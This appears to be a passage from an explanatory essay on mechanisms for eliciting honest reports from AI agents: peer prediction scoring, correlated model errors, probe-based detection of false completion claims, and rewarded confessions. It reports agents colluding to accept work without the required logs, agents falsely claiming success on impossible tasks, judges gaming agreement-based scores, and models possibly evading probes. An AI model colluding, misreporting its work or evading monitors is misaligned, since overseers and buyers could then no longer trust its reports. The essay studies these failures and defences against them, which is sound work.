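*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) fixes this by having agents judge many items. In the simplest version, the shop pays $1 if the agents agree on a design they both judged. It then takes one other design from each agent's list, making sure the two are different, and deducts $1 if the agents' reports on them match.

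| What both agents do | Agreement on the same design | Agreement on unrelated designs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Always say "good" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Report the opposite of what they think | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest judging is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more. The shop doesn't need to know how accurate the agents are. The strategy in the last row pays as much as honesty, but if there is any chance that a trusted agent judges each design, honesty becomes essentially the only equilibrium.

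If a share g of designs is good and each agent is right with probability p, the honest score is

2(2p − 1)²g(1 − g)

The paper's simplified formula omits the factor of 2, which doesn't affect the argument. The score shrinks when nearly all the designs are good. If careful judging costs an agent $1 per design, the shop has to pay at least $5.56 per point when half the designs are good, but about $29 when 95% are. This makes the method expensive for routine reviews, where most work is fine.

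### Agreement from shared habits and collusion

The repaired method rewards agents for giving matching answers that vary from one design to the next, whatever those answers are based on. Suppose both agents say "good" whenever the design document is long, and half the documents are long. They always agree on the same document and agree half the time on unrelated ones, so they score 0.50, almost three times the honest score. Colluding agents could get the same score by hashing each document and saying "good" if the hash is even.

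Dasgupta and Ghosh rule out collusion by assuming that agents don't know who else is judging the same item. This assumption may be enough for human strangers, but two copies of one language model can share a bias toward long documents without communicating.

Different models also share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the vote couldn't show which model was right.

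Judge models from different companies may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a Google model and a model from the company Writer that gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced a link between the models. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so choosing more accurate judges could make their mistakes less independent. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some confident errors, but it compared them on only 46 questions, so the result is tentative.

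Agents can also gradually begin to collude without planning to. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of agents work together for ten rounds. In each round, both agents completed a task and then accepted or rejected the other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept only after receiving the other's complete work log. But the agents could exchange only about 1,000 characters, and most logs had at least 3,000, so they should always have rejected.

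After each round, the agents learned whether their verdicts matched the quality of the work. The work was correct 87% of the time, so agents that had followed the rule usually learned that their verdicts were wrong. Many agents wrote notes to themselves that relaxed the rule, then began to accept work. Before any further training, both agents accepted without the log in 65% of rounds. They usually guessed right about the work, but their approvals provided no evidence that it was correct.

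### Peer prediction with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts peer prediction to score written answers. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is before and after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the later estimate to the earlier one. For example, if its answer raises the estimate from 20% to 40%, its score is log 2, or about 0.69.

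Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium with the highest expected payoff when everyone starts with the same beliefs about likely answers. They also prove a weaker result for differing beliefs when the groups of participants and experts are large and representative, but neither theorem covers collusion.

In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, which recovered most of the lost accuracy. This worked better than having a model with 7 billion parameters judge the answers directly, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. They suggest that a weak expert relies more on the answers it reads because it can't solve the problem itself, so a misleading answer does more damage to its prediction and gets a lower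 score.

The results are much weaker for matters of judgement. The correlation between peer prediction scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Peer prediction therefore worked best in mathematics, where a buyer could often check the answer some other way.

Dishonest majorities were also a problem. In groups of four with a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest participants scored higher when only one participant was deceptive, but deceptive ones scored higher when there were two or three of them. A smaller expert did better, although its results were mixed with three deceptive participants. A buyer would therefore first have to test possible experts on questions with known answers.

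Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, use several models to judge whether another model's answers are correct. For each pair of judges, they count how often both say "correct" (a), both say "incorrect" (d), and disagree in each direction (b and c). They then calculate

ad − bc

With 50 answers and the accuracy from the earlier example, honest judges would average 17 × 17 − 8 × 8 = 225. If one judge always says "correct", the result is 0. The payment multiplies the results from two separate batches of answers, which keeps it from being negative on average. But if one judge reverses every verdict, both results change sign and the payment stays the same. Two judges that both go by answer length would get 25 × 25 = 625 per batch, so here too judges would be paid more for sharing a habit than for being honest.

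Chen and colleagues report that their method improved factual accuracy by more than 10% over existing methods on standard benchmarks. The method also takes a majority vote, so this gain doesn't establish that the rewards made the judges honest. Each update also keeps a judge's reporting policy close to a reference policy, such as truthful reporting, so the method may depend on judges that are already fairly honest.

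### Signs of a false report inside the model

Whoever runs a model can also examine the calculations behind its report. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something from these numbers. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether an agent would falsely report that it had completed a task.

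MCAIR takes the numbers from one layer at three stages of the job: the first step, the two or three steps before the report, and the report itself. It combines them into one long list z and calculates the risk of a false report as

risk = 1/(1 + e^−(w·z + b))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The same formula works partway through a job, with the current step in place of the report. Once the numbers are available, the calculation takes less than 0.2 milliseconds.

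The data came from 3,210 runs of three open-weight models (Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B). Some runs used impossible tasks, such as summarising a file the agent couldn't open, which Guo and colleagues had designed to study upward deception. Others used similar tasks that the agent could complete. People read the reports on the impossible tasks and labelled each one as an honest admission or a false claim of success. They found 940 false claims.

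The main measure is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen false report as riskier than a randomly chosen faithful one. MCAIR scored between 0.91 and 0.93, depending on the model. The best language model judges scored 0.83 to 0.84, even though they could read the agent's work.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because a detector that recognised impossible tasks and ignored the reports would score about 0.82 on this mix. Every false report came from an impossible task, but 1,431 of the 2,270 faithful reports came from solvable ones. The judges barely beat 0.82. MCAIR does better, and its scores imply that it ranks a false claim above an honest admission of failure roughly three quarters of the time or more, so it seems to detect something about the report as well as the task.

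Xu and colleagues also used the probe to intervene. When the risk exceeded 50%, the harness prompted the agent to check its evidence and admit any failure. They tested this with three versions of the agent's instructions.

| Instructions | False reports, Qwen3-8B | With MCAIR | False reports, Gemma3-12B | With MCAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't give up | 80.9% | 19.7% | 57.9% | 18.4% |
| Neutral | 73.6% | 16.4% | 57.9% | 19.3% |
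| Report any limitations | 33.1% | 9.8% | 37.7% | 14.0% |

The average reduction is 40.6 percentage points (written as 40.6% in the abstract). Some of it may come from the wording of the intervention rather than the probe. Xu and colleagues didn't test this by giving every agent the same message. All the tasks were impossible, so the experiment also doesn't show how often the message would lead an agent to retract a true report of success.

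### Whether the reading is an index

An index has to be physically or logically tied to the property it shows. MCAIR's reading doesn't meet this requirement, because the probe learned which internal patterns accompanied false reports in its training data, and a false report can occur without those patterns. In one case, an agent had to find an ingredient in a presentation that contained only random text. It answered "Philosopher's Stone" without mentioning that the text was random, and the probe put the risk of a false report at 0.04%.

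The learned pattern also doesn't always carry over to new types of task. Probes trained without PDF tasks still did fairly well on them. But when Xu and colleagues left web research out of the training data, the probe for Qwen3-8B scored 0.498 on it, no better than guessing. A few labelled examples of each kind of outcome raised this to 0.84. Every model needs its own probe, so an operator that changes models has to collect new data and train another.

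Xu and colleagues didn't test models trained to evade the probe. If a developer rewarded a model for low probe readings, the model might learn to make the same false reports with different internal patterns. Also, only someone with access to the model's internals can run the probe. If the operator runs it, the buyer has to trust the operator's account of the reading, unless hardware attestation covers both the model and the probe.

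### Separately rewarded confessions

In December 2025, OpenAI proposed training models to write "confessions". After finishing a task, the model writes a second report on whether it followed its instructions. The reward for this report depends only on its honesty and doesn't change the reward for the task.

Suppose a model skipped the tests but received 10 points by falsely claiming they passed. If one reward covered both the task and the confession, admitting this could lose the model all 10 points. With separate rewards, it keeps the 10 points and can earn another for an honest confession. Let q be the chance that the confession's grader catches a concealed fault, and f the chance that it wrongly marks down a true confession. Confessing earns 1 − f points on average and concealing earns 1 − q, so confessing earns more whenever q is greater than f. This can hold even if the grader misses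 most concealed faults, because admitting a fault doesn't reduce the task reward.

This gives the model a reason to reveal that it cheated, but not to stop cheating. The separation also has to last, because if buyers refuse to pay for work that comes with a confession, operators will prefer models that confess less or will withhold the confessions.

Luo and colleagues tested a related separation of rewards, although their agents judged each other's work instead of confessing their own faults. In training, an agent lost a point for accepting work without the log and lost nothing for rejecting it. With the log, it gained a point for a correct verdict and lost one for a wrong verdict. For the steps in which it solved its own task, it received a separate reward based on whether its answer was correct. The share of rounds in which agents jointly accepted work without the log fell from 65% to 1%,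 and their performance on their own tasks did not detectably change. When the same training omitted the separate reward, the agents got worse at their own tasks.

A confession can reveal only faults that the model can recognise. Suppose 200 of 1,000 jobs contain a fault, and the model recognises and confesses 120 of them. It reports no fault in the other 880 jobs, but 80 of those (9%) are faulty. A report of no fault therefore lowers the chance of a fault from 20% to 9%, and the remaining faults are all ones the model did not notice. In the OverclaimBench follow-up, a model approved a defective proof after restating the faulty step correctly, and a confession might well have repeated that error.

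### From one honest report to an honest disposition

An agent has an honest disposition if it tends to report truthfully across many situations, including unfamiliar ones and ones where lying would benefit it. An agent that tells the truth only because peer prediction rewards it doesn't have this disposition, and it may start lying when the rewards change.

One honest report is weak evidence that an agent is generally honest, and even a long run of them leaves room for doubt. An agent that misreports 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of making 100 honest reports in a row. The run also provides little evidence of how honestly the agent will report on other kinds of work, or on the same work under different instructions. Qwen3-8B made false reports on 81% of the impossible tasks when instructed not to give up, but on 33% when instructed to report limitations. An operator could pass a buyer's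 honesty test with the second set of instructions and then switch to the first.

An agent's behaviour can also change when nobody edits its instructions. In the first round of Luo and colleagues' experiment, no pair of agents jointly accepted work without the log, but most pairs were doing so a few rounds later. A buyer that watched only the first round might have wrongly concluded that the agents would keep to the rule.

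The agents that Luo and colleagues trained provide better evidence of a stable disposition. These agents were trained on games of only six rounds, but they mostly kept to the rule for all ten rounds of the test. They also mostly kept to it when the researchers reworded it, changed the message limit or paired them with an untrained agent that accepted work freely. They still sometimes wrote notes in favour of relaxing the rule, but acted on these notes in the next round only 9% of the time, compared with 72% before training.

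All of this evidence concerns one rule in one kind of game. It doesn't show that an agent trained to reject work without a log would also admit how many files it had left unread.
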